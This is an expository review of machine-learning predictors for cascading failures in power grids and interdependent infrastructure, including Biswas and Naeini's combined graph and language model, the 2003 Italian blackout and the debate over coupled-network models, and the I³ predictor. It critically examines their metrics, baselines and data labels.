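In earlier work, Biswas and Naeini found that *S* often peaks before the grid first splits into islands. On average, however, it takes until about step 8 on the 118-bus grid and step 11 on the 300-bus grid for both events to occur, so after four steps some of these figures often have to be marked as unavailable in the text.

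The text also seems too long for the model, whose input Biswas and Naeini limited to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Four flows for each of 411 lines come to 1,644 numbers, so the full list cannot have fitted. The 118-bus grid needs only 744 numbers, but a number such as −19.15 takes several tokens, so that list was probably too long as well. The language model must have worked from a shortened text. The summary figures were probably kept, since they raised its score on both grids, but the list of adjacent lines made no difference to its F1 on either.

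### How the gate combines the two models

Each model gives every class a score. A third, smaller network, the gate, looks at both models' internal features and chooses a weight *g* for each cascade:

combined score = *g* × graph score + (1 − *g*) × language score

Suppose the graph model gives "large" a score of 2 and "medium" a score of 1, while the language model gives them 0.5 and 2.5. If *g* is 0.2, the combined scores are 0.8 for large and 2.2 for medium, so the prediction is medium. If *g* is 0.8, the scores are 1.7 and 1.3, so the prediction is large.

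Biswas and Naeini restrict *g* to between 0.2 and 0.8, so both models always contribute. They also penalise the gate during training if its average weight moves away from 0.5. The gate is trained on the 118-bus grid, where both models do well, so it gets little training in how to weight a model that may become unreliable on a new grid.

### Results before and after the move

The table gives F1, averaged over the four classes and weighted by class size, for models tested on the grid they were trained on. It also gives accuracy for models trained on the 118-bus grid and tested on the 300-bus grid. In the last column, the models were also given 1,000 labelled cascades from the 300-bus grid.

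| Model | F1, 118 buses | F1, 300 buses | Accuracy after the move | With 1,000 labelled cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Graph model alone | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Language model, flows and summary figures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Language model, flows only | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

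On the 118-bus grid, a random forest does as well as the combination with a tiny fraction of the computation. On the 300-bus grid, the combination scores much higher, but the comparison is uneven because the forest received only the flows. Given only the flows, the language model scores 0.85, still above the forest's 0.79.

After the move to the 300-bus grid, the useful baseline is 44 per cent, the accuracy of always guessing "large", the most common class there. Someone who knew only the 118-bus data would guess "medium" and be right 41 per cent of the time. The combination's 72 per cent accuracy closes half the gap between 44 and 100 per cent, and the forest's 68 per cent closes 43 per cent of it. The graph model closes only about a fifth, although it was the best single model when trained on the 300-bus grid itself.

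Papaioannou, Tsantilas and colleagues (2026), in *MxGPS*, found a similar pattern in models that calculate power flows, which they call "topology overfitting". For the models with the lowest error on their training grids, error rose by 190 to 1,400 per cent on new grids. A model trained on two tasks at once started with a higher error, but it rose by only 39 per cent. These percentages exaggerate the reversal in the models' ranking, because a very small error can grow ninefold and still be smaller than another model's.

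Biswas and Naeini attribute the combination's advantage on the new grid to "language-based reasoning". The evidence for this is thin, since the language model given only flows beats the forest by one percentage point. It is also unclear how the forest made its predictions on the new grid. A forest trained on 744 flows cannot accept 1,644 without some conversion, which Biswas and Naeini do not describe, and line 54 on one grid does not correspond to line 54 on the other.

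### What the new grid still has to supply

In Biswas and Naeini's test without labelled cascades from the 300-bus grid, the graph model and the combination were still trained on unlabelled cascades from that grid. A penalty during training pushed each to represent both grids' cascades by features with similar variances and correlations. The labels came only from the 118-bus grid. Biswas and Naeini call this test "zero-shot", though the term usually means that a model has had no examples of the new task.

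This affects the scores less than it affects the practical claim. Repeating the procedure for a new grid requires a simulator of that grid to produce the unlabelled cascades. Once the simulator has computed four steps of a cascade, it can run to the end and produce the label too. The forest and the stand-alone language models did not use this alignment, so their scores are a cleaner test of transfer.

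The result with 1,000 labelled cascades is more impressive. The combination scores 0.83, slightly better than a forest (0.79) or an ordinary neural network (0.81) trained on all 21,000 training cascades from the 300-bus grid. It also beats both of its own parts by at least 7 points, which suggests that the two parts make different mistakes. If each simulation took a second, 1,000 cascades would take 17 minutes and 21,000 would take nearly six hours. That difference could matter on a grid whose layout changes every day.

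Biswas and Naeini do not report how the combination performs when trained on those 1,000 cascades alone, so the contribution of the 118-bus training is unknown. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) includes such a comparison for a different task, finding the cheapest generator settings. A model trained on grids of up to 500 buses, then fine-tuned on a small sample from a 2,000-bus grid, came within 0.5 per cent of the lowest cost, compared with 1.4 per cent for a model trained only on that sample. Without fine-tuning, the first model's predictions were worse by orders of magnitude.

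### A model trained on three countries

Some designs must be retrained to work on a new grid. In *Cascading failure sequence prediction* (2026), the transformer's "words" are the lines of one grid, so another grid would need a new vocabulary.

*Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention* avoids this by describing each line only by the round in which it failed. The model was trained on the 2013 grids of Portugal, Germany and France, then applied without retraining to the 2019 grids of those countries and of Switzerland, Great Britain and Spain. The Swiss, British and Spanish grids share no lines with the training grids. In the model data, the German grid had grown from 433 to 827 lines and the French grid from 860 to 1,459.

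The model achieved a perfect F1 of 1.00 on all six grids, but it was not making predictions, because its input included the round in which each line failed and it had to return the same information. Its designers acknowledge that they would expect a high score.

The more useful output is a ranking of vulnerable lines, based on how much weight the model gives each line when processing 100 cascades from the new grid. The designers checked the ranking against 1,000 other cascades, in which the top tenth of lines had an average vulnerability of 0.441. The top tenth averaged 0.215 when lines were ranked by their share of power flow and 0.185 when the ranking was based on PageRank, a measure of importance in networks. The advantage was largest for lines that fail late in long cascades.

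However, the two rankings used for comparison drew on no cascades from the new grid. A fairer comparison would be a count of how often each line failed in the same 100 cascades, which requires no learning. The simulator also uses the DC approximation, so the result shows transfer only between grid layouts under one set of failure rules. Biswas and Naeini's experiment has the same limitation.

### The largest cascades

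A warning about a cascade's final size is most valuable when the cascade will be very large. Even when trained on the 300-bus grid, the combination recognises only 79 per cent of very large cascades after four steps, missing about 58 of the roughly 277 in the test set. After eight steps, it recognises 90 per cent and misses about 28.

The average score barely reflects this because very large cascades make up less than 5 per cent of the data. Missing all of them would lower the model's overall recall only from about 0.91 to 0.87. Biswas and Naeini report only overall scores for the models moved from 118 to 300 buses. A model that never predicted "very large" could reach an accuracy of 0.95, so the transferred model's score of 0.83 doesn't show that it can recognise very large cascades.

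Some misses are less serious than others, because an operator still has reason to act if the predictor labels a very large cascade as "large". It is unknown how many of the 58 misses were of this kind.

The per-class scores are also inconsistent. When every cascade gets exactly one label, a cascade missed in one class becomes a false alarm in another, so if precision is higher than recall in one class, it must be lower in at least one other. On the 118-bus grid after four steps, precision is higher in all four classes, by 5 to 13 points. On the 300-bus grid, it is higher in three and equal in the fourth. The 79 per cent should therefore be treated as approximate.

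### Steps without a clock

Each step in these simulations is one more line failure. Like a step in PI-GN-JODE, it has no fixed length in seconds. Biswas and Naeini treat failures that happen almost together as separate steps in rapid succession. The first few failures in Ohio in 2003 took about an hour, which would have left time to use a forecast, but in Spain in 2025 far more than four power plants tripped within seconds.

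*Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) describes a simulator that models when failures happen. In its example on a 2,383-bus grid, components failed slowly at first and then faster and faster. In its example on a 39-bus grid, two buses shed load about 55 seconds into the simulation, and two more branches tripped 0.22 seconds later.

*A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) identifies a "latent period" in simulated cascades, during which lines fail but the grid still supplies at least 95 per cent of the original demand. Redirecting power during this period may prevent a large blackout. The period lasts longer when lines have more spare capacity, so operators of a heavily loaded grid have fewer steps in which to act on a prediction.

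Simple simulators also represent the early steps of a cascade best. Bialek and colleagues report an Italian comparison that shows this, and *Prediction of cascading failures and simultaneous learning of functional connectivity* (2022) cites others. Biswas and Naeini's model takes its input from the early steps, but its training label, the cascade's final size, depends on the later steps.

### How often an alarm would be right

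Nearly half of the simulated cascades on the 300-bus grid take out more than 30 per cent of the lines. Real cascades are far smaller. The longest in the Bonneville log had 143 outages on a network of 614 lines.

This difference affects precision. When the combination predicts a very large cascade on the 300-bus grid, it is right 82 per cent of the time. From the class sizes, it raises a false alarm in about 0.8 per cent of the other cascades. If that rate stayed the same while very large cascades became rarer, precision would fall sharply:

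| Share of cascades that become very large | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 4.6% (the simulated data) | 82% |
| 0.5% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The right share for a real grid is hard to estimate. An operator would consult the model only after four steps, and most outages end before then. Dobson's analysis of the Bonneville log implies that about 3 per cent of cascades reach a fourth generation and about one in seven of those reaches a tenth. During storms, 12 per cent reach a fourth generation and nearly a third of those reach a tenth. But a cascade of ten generations is much milder than the loss of 60 per cent of a grid's lines, and there is no example of such a loss in the log.

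The false-alarm rate could also be lower in practice. Most false alarms probably come from cascades in the neighbouring "large" class, which would also be rare, and the model recognised small cascades on the 300-bus grid almost perfectly. A utility could check this by testing the model on simulated cascades in realistic proportions, although it would need a great many to include enough very large ones.

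## The 2003 Italian blackout and the dispute over coupled networks

Most of the predictors described so far cover only the power grid. Before extending them to telephones, railways and roads, researchers need to know whether failures in those networks can spread back to the grid and enlarge a blackout. This can happen only if the dependence is two-way, meaning that the grid also needs the other network. The dependence is one-way if, for example, phone masts need electricity but the grid can run without them.

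The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 is the standard example of such a cascade. It affected more than 56 million people and trapped 30,000 on trains, according to Johnson's *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003*.

### How Italy lost its power

The official investigation by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, traced the blackout to a tree in Switzerland (*Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout*, 2004). At 03:00 that Sunday, Italy was importing 6,951 MW, a quarter of its total load. At 03:01 a Swiss line loaded to 86 per cent of its limit flashed over to the tree and tripped. Operators tried to reconnect it, but a protective device blocked them because the voltages at the line's two ends were 42 degrees out of phase, above the device's 30-degree limit.

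A second Swiss line now carried about 110 per cent of its rating, which it could do safely for about 15 minutes. Under its checklist for this case, the Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, was to phone GRTN, the Italian grid operator, and ask it to stop the pumps refilling Italy's storage reservoirs. The pumps were using about 3,500 MW, and GRTN could have stopped them within about five minutes. ETRANS phoned at 03:11 but asked only for a 300 MW cut in imports, which took effect at 03:21. Four minutes later the second line also hit a tree. The remaining lines to Italy tripped within about 12 seconds.

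Italy then had 6,646 MW less supply than it needed, and its grid frequency fell. Relays automatically disconnected about 10,900 MW of pumps and customers, more than enough to offset the lost imports. However, voltage in northern Italy had collapsed during the separation, and power stations producing another 7,532 MW disconnected, bringing the total loss of supply to about 14,200 MW. The automatic response of generators and demand to the falling frequency offset another 1,400 MW, which left a gap of 1,900 MW. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the frequency reached 47.5 Hz, the level at which the remaining generators disconnect.

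UCTE does not attribute the blackout, or the power plant trips during it, to lost communications. It names four root causes: the failed reconnection, the operators' lack of urgency, the instability of voltage and synchronism, and possibly poor tree-cutting. It also lists the reasons owners gave for the trips of 62 large thermal units, such as low frequency, turbine protection and loss of the current that magnetises the generator. One minor cause was low pressure in gas from a "metallurgical pipeline", which shows a slight dependence on another network.

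The relays that shed load in Italy act on the frequency they measure locally, so they would have worked without communications. In May 1993, when most of the Italian grid separated from Europe with a shortage of 4,100 MW, they shed enough load to stabilise the frequency at about 48.8 Hz. UCTE attributes the different outcome in 2003 mainly to the instability during the separation.

The communication problem before the collapse was between people at ETRANS and GRTN. ETRANS says it told GRTN about the lost line and the overload, but GRTN says ETRANS mentioned neither and asked only for the 300 MW. Neither company gave the investigators a recording.

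### How the blackout became an example of feedback

Islam and colleagues give a different account, citing a 2010 paper by the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and others. In their version, one power station disconnected, which caused several communication nodes to fail. The grid could then no longer be monitored effectively, and more power stations and lines failed as a result.

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this story with maps of Italy, assuming that each server depended on the nearest power station. In the maps, one station fails and shuts down four servers, three more servers lose their connection to the main network, and the failure spreads to more than half of the system. The caption describes the maps as a "cartoon" of what happens when the model runs on the Italian networks, so they are not a reconstruction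 of the blackout, although they look like one. In UCTE's record, by contrast, Italian power stations began to trip only after both Swiss lines had gone out of service.

The blackout is therefore poor evidence for the model. The model may still describe other systems, or a future grid that depends more on communications, so its assumptions are worth examining.

### Two networks that need each other

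Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) set out the model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, an early version of the 2010 paper. It has two networks with the same number of nodes, such as power stations and servers, and each node is paired with one in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network.

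Suppose station 1 fails. Server 1 loses its power and fails too. If server 2 reached the rest of its network only through server 1, it also fails, and so does station 2, which depends on it. If station 3 reached the rest of the grid only through station 2, it fails along with server 3. This continues until both networks have the same set of working nodes.

For random networks the outcome can be calculated exactly. Let *k* be the mean degree, meaning the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and *S* the share still working at the end. In a single network, a surviving node works if at least one of its links leads to the main cluster:

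*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

In the coupled pair, it needs such a link in both networks, so the bracket appears twice:

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

When *S* is small, the right side of the first equation is about *pkS*, so a small cluster can hold together if *pk* is above 1. The network therefore shrinks gradually to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. For the coupled pair, the right side of the second equation is about *pk*²*S*², which is much smaller than *S*. A small cluster cannot hold together there, so the pair either keeps a large cluster or collapses completely. Buldyrev and colleagues find that the collapse comes at *p* = 2.4554/*k*, when a share of 1.2564/*k* is still working.

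With an average of four links per node, the numbers are:

| | Single network | Coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Critical surviving share | 1/4 = 25% | 2.4554/4 = 61% |
| Initial loss that destroys it | 75% | 39% |
| Share working just before collapse | Close to 0 | 31% |

After losing 39 per cent of its nodes, the single network would still have about 54 per cent of its original nodes working, while the coupled pair would have none.

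The coupling also removes an advantage of hubs, which are nodes with many links. A single network with hubs survives random failures well because most failures hit nodes with few links. In the coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail when that partner fails.

Such a cascade would be difficult to forecast from its early stages. Havlin and colleagues show simulations of network pairs with 128,000 nodes, started just below the threshold. The share of nodes still working stays almost level for many stages, then suddenly drops to zero in some runs and settles at a stable value in others. A predictor given only the first few stages would have much the same data in both cases.

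Backup power makes the collapse less abrupt because fewer nodes then depend on the other network. Havlin and colleagues report that two coupled networks still collapse suddenly when 80 per cent of nodes are dependent, but decline gradually, much like a single network, when only 10 per cent are.

### When communications help to control the grid

In this model, a server can affect a power station only by failing. Real grid operators install communication systems because those systems are useful, and Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) included that benefit in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*.

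They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, which gives a mean degree of 2.42. A fully coupled pair of random networks with a mean degree below 2.4554 would collapse even without an initial failure. Real grids can work with so few links because engineers lay them out to keep every substation connected, so the thresholds for random networks should not be applied directly to a power grid.

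Korkali and colleagues made the communications network by copying the grid's layout and moving 10 per cent of the links at random. They removed 5 per cent of the grid's nodes, about 119 substations, then calculated the new flows with the DC approximation and tripped overloaded lines. Once per simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements from every node it could still reach and chose the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloads. They repeated this with 1,000 random failures and counted how often the grid still served at least half of its original demand.

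They varied the share of substations with a communications link and tested three sets of rules, along with their own version of the Buldyrev model:

| Model | When a substation loses power | When its communications fail | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev | Communications fail at once | Substation fails at once | Harmful |
| "Vulnerable" | Communications may fail | Generation and load there trip at once | Harmful |
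| "Intermediate" | Communications may fail | Substation runs on local controls | Helpful |
| "Ideal" | Batteries keep communications working | Does not arise | Helpful |

In the two middle rows, a substation's communications node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has been cut off. If the substation has lost half its load, that probability is 0.5.

The dispute depends on whether a substation shuts down when it loses contact with the control centre. The versions in these two rows both calculate power flows and have a control centre that relieves overloads, but changing this assumption alone reverses the result. More realistic physics is not enough to make coupling beneficial.

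The two studies also use "coupling" to mean different things. Buldyrev and colleagues use more coupling to mean more stations that the other network can bring down, while Korkali and colleagues use it to mean more stations that the control centre can see and adjust. Someone who read only the abstracts could think the studies had measured the same quantity and found opposite effects.

The Italian record supports the rule in the "Intermediate" version. From 06:31 to 13:17, during restoration, the control centre in Rome received no data from the areas around Florence and north of Rome. In those hours, crews brought power back to Tuscany and to a large power station north of Rome, and by 13:17 they had finished reconnecting the capital. Evidently, substations could operate while the control centre received no data from them.

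The size of the benefit is less certain. The simulated control centre always finds the best available action, and every generator and load it can reach responds as instructed. In Italy, operators had more than 20 minutes and working telephones but did not stop the pumps in time. The study also uses a grid with no central control as its baseline. Since real grids already have control rooms, it is better evidence that losing them would be harmful than that adding more communications would help. It does not include false commands or cyber-attacks, although Islam and colleagues mention an attack that caused outages in Ukraine in 2015. Such an attack can spread from communications to the grid without an initial loss of power.

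Links between neighbouring power grids carry load, which creates another trade-off. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds that a few such links reduce a grid's largest cascades because the neighbour can absorb some of the excess load, but that too many increase them because the neighbour can also pass on its own excess.

### Lost telephones and slow restoration

Communications failures did affect the Italian blackout after the collapse. The loss of data at 06:31 came when a telecommunications company's network became unavailable, three hours after the country went dark. The timing would fit backup batteries running out, though UCTE does not give a cause. From 08:50 the control centre also lost data from the Naples and Palermo areas, for three to four and a half hours.

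GRTN sent staff to important substations to operate switches by hand and gave them instructions by telephone. Power returned to nearly all of northern Italy before 08:00, to central Italy around 12:00, to the rest of the mainland at 17:00 and to Sicily at 21:40.

UCTE is not entirely consistent about how much the lost communications mattered. It says the first data loss had little effect on restoration time. Elsewhere it says the wider loss complicated the work in central and southern Italy, and that problems with switching, mainly by remote control, made restoration slower than operators wanted. Korkali and colleagues conclude that communications failures made the blackout longer but did not make it spread further. That is a fair reading, although nobody has estimated how many hours the failures added.

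The delay had many other causes. Of the 31 thermal units that tried to keep running by powering only their own equipment, eight succeeded. Some stations designed to start without outside power failed to do so. The blackout had also interrupted the refilling of the storage reservoirs, so hydroelectric stations began to run short of water. GRTN and ETRANS nevertheless thought communications important enough to install direct telephone lines that did not depend on any other carrier.

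The power failure affected trains almost at once and telecommunications after some hours. The telecommunications failures, in turn, affected the grid only by delaying its repair.

The 2025 Iberian blackout also stopped trains and cut off telephones, but these failures are very unlikely to have enlarged it. Relays began to disconnect large numbers of customers only about five seconds before the last link to France stopped, so a phone mast with even one minute of battery power would have outlasted the collapse. If telephone failures affected the grid at all, they probably did so during restoration, which took hours, long enough for batteries to run out. The operators' communication logs would be better evidence of this than the record of voltages and trips.

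Railways and roads have even less influence on a cascade in progress. The grid does not depend on trains minute to minute, and it needs roads mainly for repairs. Korkali and colleagues recommend batteries for traffic signals on important roads as a fairly cheap way to make transport less dependent on electricity.

### What a learned model would need to know

A model trained on blackouts such as these would quickly learn that telephones fail after the power does. Learning whether telephone failures harm the grid would be much harder, because the two usually fail in the same places for several reasons at once. In Italy, the centre and south lost communications and recovered late, but the south also had faulty switches, excessive voltages and few working power stations nearby. A model given only the times of failure and recovery would probably overestimate how much the telephone failures delayed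 recovery.

Simulated data would not solve this problem, because a surrogate trained on data from Buldyrev's rules would learn that coupling is harmful, while one trained on data from the "Intermediate" rules would learn that it is helpful. The same caution applies to Roy and Hylviu's surrogate for power and communication networks.

In *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026) started with 1.39 million records of power outages in American counties from 2015 to 2023, and multiplied each outage's duration by the largest number of customers affected. They then identified the counties that ranked in the worst 10% year after year, and grouped them into regions where simulated cascades could begin. In the most severe scenarios, communications equipment failed at 2.5 times the rate of power buses.

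The outage records make the starting points more realistic than random ones. But they contain no communications failures, so the figure of 2.5 comes from the simulator's rules about which equipment depends on which. Ganbold and colleagues could not have learned those rules from records of power outages alone.

To learn them from real events, a model would need at least four kinds of data:

- **Connections:** which substation supplies each mast, router and railway section, and which communication links each substation uses.
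- **Times:** failures and recoveries in all the networks, recorded on the same clock. For the cascade itself the times must be accurate to a second or better, while for restoration a minute is enough.
- **Backup power:** how long each battery or generator was expected to last, and when it actually ran out.
- **Loss of function:** whether a substation that lost contact tripped, kept running on local controls, or had to wait for a crew.

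The most useful evidence for settling the dispute is whether substations keep running after losing contact with their control centre. Researchers would not have to wait for a blackout to collect it, because logs can show what happened when contact was lost on an ordinary day. Such incidents are presumably far more common than national blackouts. Because the communications fail while the power is still on, these incidents also separate the grid's dependence on communications from the communications network's dependence on power.

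## A learned predictor for electricity, road and mobile networks together

I³ (short for "Integrated Interdependent Infrastructure") is a graph neural network that models electricity, road and mobile phone networks together. Tang, Piao and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describe it in *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* (2025). It takes a map of the three networks and a list of nodes that have just failed, and predicts which nodes will be out of service once the failure has stopped spreading.

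The predictor's reported scores are high on both a simulated city and real network maps combined with the Bonneville outage records. Those records cover only power lines, so how to interpret the second result depends on where the road and mobile failures came from.

### The simulated city

The city has 10,227 electricity nodes, 4,825 road nodes and 20,229 communication nodes. Tang and colleagues made up to 20 nodes fail at random and used an urban simulator to work out which others would then fail. They did this 100 times for each number of initial failures, for about 2,100 cascades in total, and kept a fifth of them for testing. Every cascade used the same city layout, so the test does not show whether I³ would work in another city.

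Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the failure rules in *Detecting Vulnerable Nodes in Urban Infrastructure Interdependent Network*. Their city is probably the same one, since they belong to the same research group and their road network also has 4,825 nodes. Electricity flows down a tree from 220 kV stations to 110 kV stations, 10 kV stations and finally traffic lights. When a station fails, whatever depends on it stops working. A 110 kV station typically has only one 220 kV station above it, so no other station can take over the supply, whereas a grid that meets the N-1 rule would have a second route.

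Mao and colleagues trained a program to find the most damaging nodes to attack in this city, and destroying fewer than ten of them cut the power supplied by about half. They say the program worked out the cascading rule from the data alone, which is true, but it was a rule they had written into the simulator.

I³ adds links from the electricity network to phone masts and buildings, and from masts to the buildings they serve. Tang and colleagues describe no dependencies that run back to the grid, so the city lacks the two-way feedback that the theory of coupled collapse depends on.

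### One failure, step by step

Suppose a 110 kV station supplies a 10 kV station, which supplies a traffic light and a phone mast. If the 110 kV station fails, the other three will fail too. I³ has no access to the simulator's rules, so it has to learn this from examples.

Encoders first turn each node into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. I³ has one encoder for the whole city and one for each network. The 10 kV station therefore gets two embeddings, one for its place among the power stations and one for its place in the city, including the light and the mast it supplies.

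The encoders build on three pre-training tasks, which come before the main training. In the first, I³ learns the layout of the networks. For any two nodes, it multiplies their embeddings together to get a score *s*, which should be higher for linked pairs than for unlinked ones by at least a margin *M*. The penalty is

max(0, *M* − *s*(linked) + *s*(unlinked))

If the station scores 0.9 with its traffic light and 0.3 with a light across town, a margin of 1 gives a penalty of 0.4. More training would push the two scores further apart.

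The second task is to estimate distance from the failure. A pooling network merges nodes into larger and larger clusters and learns to estimate the average number of links between the city's nodes and the failed one. At each level of clustering, every node then receives its cluster's average distance minus the city's average. If the city's average is 12 links and the traffic light's cluster averages 4, the light receives −8, which marks it as close to the failure. Distance is a good guide in a tree-shaped network but less useful on a transmission grid, where most outages in the Bonneville log jumped past the neighbouring lines.

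The third task, "initial node enhancement", addresses over-smoothing. Each round of message passing blends a node with its neighbours, so after several rounds a single failure among 35,000 nodes barely affects the embeddings. I³ therefore also spreads the labels "failed" and "working" through the network. One small model predicts a node's label from its features, another predicts it from the neighbours' labels, and each trains on the other's predictions. The embeddings of the 10 kV station, the light and the mast then indicate much more strongly that something nearby has failed.

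The decoder turns the embeddings into predictions and treats each kind of link differently. It updates the state *h*ᵢ of node *i* by

*h*ᵢ ← σ( **W**₀*h*ᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ **W**ᵣ*h*ⱼ / *c*ᵢᵣ )

The index *r* runs over the kinds of link, and *j* over the nodes joined to *i* by that kind. The number *c*ᵢᵣ adjusts for how many such neighbours there are, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Each kind of link has its own matrix **W**, whereas an ordinary graph network uses the same one for every link. The model can therefore give a failed station a large effect on the traffic light it supplies, and a traffic light without power only a small effect on the next junction.

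I³ outputs a probability of failure for each node. In this example, the probability should be high for the 10 kV station, the light and the mast, and low for a light on another supply. Losing the mast may not put its area out of service, because Tang and colleagues count an area as out of service only if more than half of its masts have failed. An area with five masts can lose two and still count as in service.

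### Scores on the city and on the real maps

One of the scores is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of failures a model detects against its rate of false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed node gets a higher predicted probability of failure than a randomly chosen surviving one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike PR-AUC, AUC does not depend on how rare failures are, so a model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

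On the simulated city, I³ has a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.93. For every 100 nodes that fail, it correctly predicts 93 and wrongly predicts the failure of another 36 that keep working. On the real maps, its precision is 0.83 and its recall is 0.94.

| Model | AUC, simulated city | F1, simulated city | AUC, real maps | F1, real maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I³ | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
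| MHGCN | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| HINT | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Standard graph convolutional network | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Tang and colleagues advertise a 31.94 per cent gain in AUC over leading models. That figure comes from comparing I³ with HINT on the simulated city (0.95 / 0.72 = 1.319), and the advertised gains in precision, recall and F1 are also over HINT. HINT is a 2018 model that applies fixed rules, does not train on the data and cannot handle roads. The strongest rival is MHGCN, a 2022 graph neural network built for networks with several kinds of links. I³'s AUC is 25 per cent higher than MHGCN's on the simulated city and about 5 per cent higher on the real maps.

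Even the 5 per cent is uncertain. Tang and colleagues report scores of 0.97 ± 0.18 for I³ and 0.92 ± 0.16 for MHGCN, and these margins are much larger than the difference between the scores. They do not define the margins, which cannot be standard deviations over the five rounds of testing, because five scores that average 0.97, with none above 1, have a standard deviation of at most about 0.07.

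They also removed parts of I³ one at a time and tested it again on the simulated city:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Without the distance task | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Without the layout task | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Without initial node enhancement | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Same treatment for every kind of link | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

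I³ hardly works if it lacks either a strong signal of where the failure began or separate treatment of each kind of link. A model needs both to learn that when a station fails, whatever it supplies also fails. A short program could apply that rule directly by following the supply links down from the failed nodes. Tang and colleagues did not compare I³ with such a program, so it is hard to tell how much I³ learned beyond the rule.

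Tang and colleagues also tested whether I³ can predict tipping points. When all the initial failures are power stations, the damage in the simulator stays local up to a certain number of failures, then suddenly spreads across the city. I³ predicts that number well, while a model given only one of the networks overestimates it. They measure damage to roads by counting the pairs of junctions that remain connected. Splitting ten connected junctions into two separate groups of five reduces the count from 45 pairs to 20. This measure treats a junction as closed when its traffic light loses power, although drivers can usually still cross it slowly.

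### Where the road and mobile failures came from

The real maps contain 684 electricity nodes from Bonneville's map data, 7,190 road nodes from the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics and 12,992 communication nodes from OpenCellID, a public database of phone masts. Tang and colleagues cite 684 cascade records from Bonneville's outage log for the failures.

That log contains no traffic lights or phone masts, and the road and mast data come from maps, which do not record failures. Yet I³ has an F1 of 0.84 for roads and 0.89 for communications, so the nodes in those networks must have had labels. Tang and colleagues do not explain in the paper how they produced these labels, but refer readers to their code repository for how they built the dataset.

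The failure labels most likely come from a rule like the one in the simulated city, where a light or mast fails when the station linked to it fails. The maps support this. A network of n nodes needs at least n − 1 links to be connected, but the road map has only 3,845 links for its 7,190 nodes, so it must be in at least 3,345 separate pieces. The communications map is in at least 6,976. Failures can hardly spread between junctions or between masts on such maps, so most would have to arrive through the electricity links. All the models in the comparison also score better on the real maps than on the simulated city, which would be surprising if the labels were messy observations from three sectors.

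If a rule produced the labels, the road and mobile scores are not evidence of how real lights and masts fail. This affects nearly the whole result, because only 3 per cent of the nodes on the real maps are electricity nodes.

The electricity labels are also hard to interpret, because they come from Bonneville's log of line outages, whereas Tang and colleagues describe the electricity nodes as power stations. When a line trips, the stations at its ends usually keep their supply through other lines, so most of these outages would not have cut power to any traffic lights.

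High scores for electricity may also be easy to reach. In the full Bonneville log, about 72 per cent of outages belong to the first generation of their cascade. A model that predicted no spread and returned only the initial failures would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.72, giving an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for I³. The comparison is rough because Tang and colleagues used only 684 records and do not state whether the initial failures count towards the score.

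Tang and colleagues give I³ a typical error of 865 in the number of electricity nodes that fail, but the electricity network has only 684 nodes. The error must refer to something else, so it is risky to rely on the other scores they list for electricity alone.

### Flows, batteries, repair crews and time

I³ records each node's initial state only as working or failed. It therefore makes the same prediction whether a substation fails at three in the morning or at peak demand, although neighbouring lines may have room for its load only at night. Tang and colleagues name power-flow calculations and timing as future work.

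Timing matters even more for the other two networks. A traffic light without a battery goes dark as soon as the power fails, but a mast with a four-hour battery fails only if crews take longer than four hours to restore the supply. To predict whether the mast will fail, a model needs the battery's capacity and an estimate of the repair time, and I³ has neither.

A "final" set of failures is also hard to define, because crews eventually repair nearly everything, so the set only makes sense at a chosen moment. Five minutes into a blackout, the traffic lights may be out while the mobile masts still work. Five hours in, the traffic lights may have power again while masts in another district have just run out of battery. An emergency planner would need a separate list of failures for each of these moments.

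### Recorded outages and written rules

Some researchers write the dependencies down instead of training a model to find them. In an example from *On Hardening Problems in Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2017), a control centre needs both electricity and communications, and its electricity can come from the grid or from a battery:

control centre works ← (grid supply OR battery) AND communications route

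Every component in that model either works or fails. *A New Model to Analyze Power and Communication System Intra-and-Inter Dependencies* (2020) adds a middle state. In its Modified Implicative Interdependency Model (MIIM), a component has the value 2 if it works fully, 1 if it works partially and 0 if it has failed. One communications device, for instance, drops to 1 if it loses a gateway, and it needs power from at least one of several buses to work at all. Like other cascade simulators, MIIM applies its rules until no component changes state.

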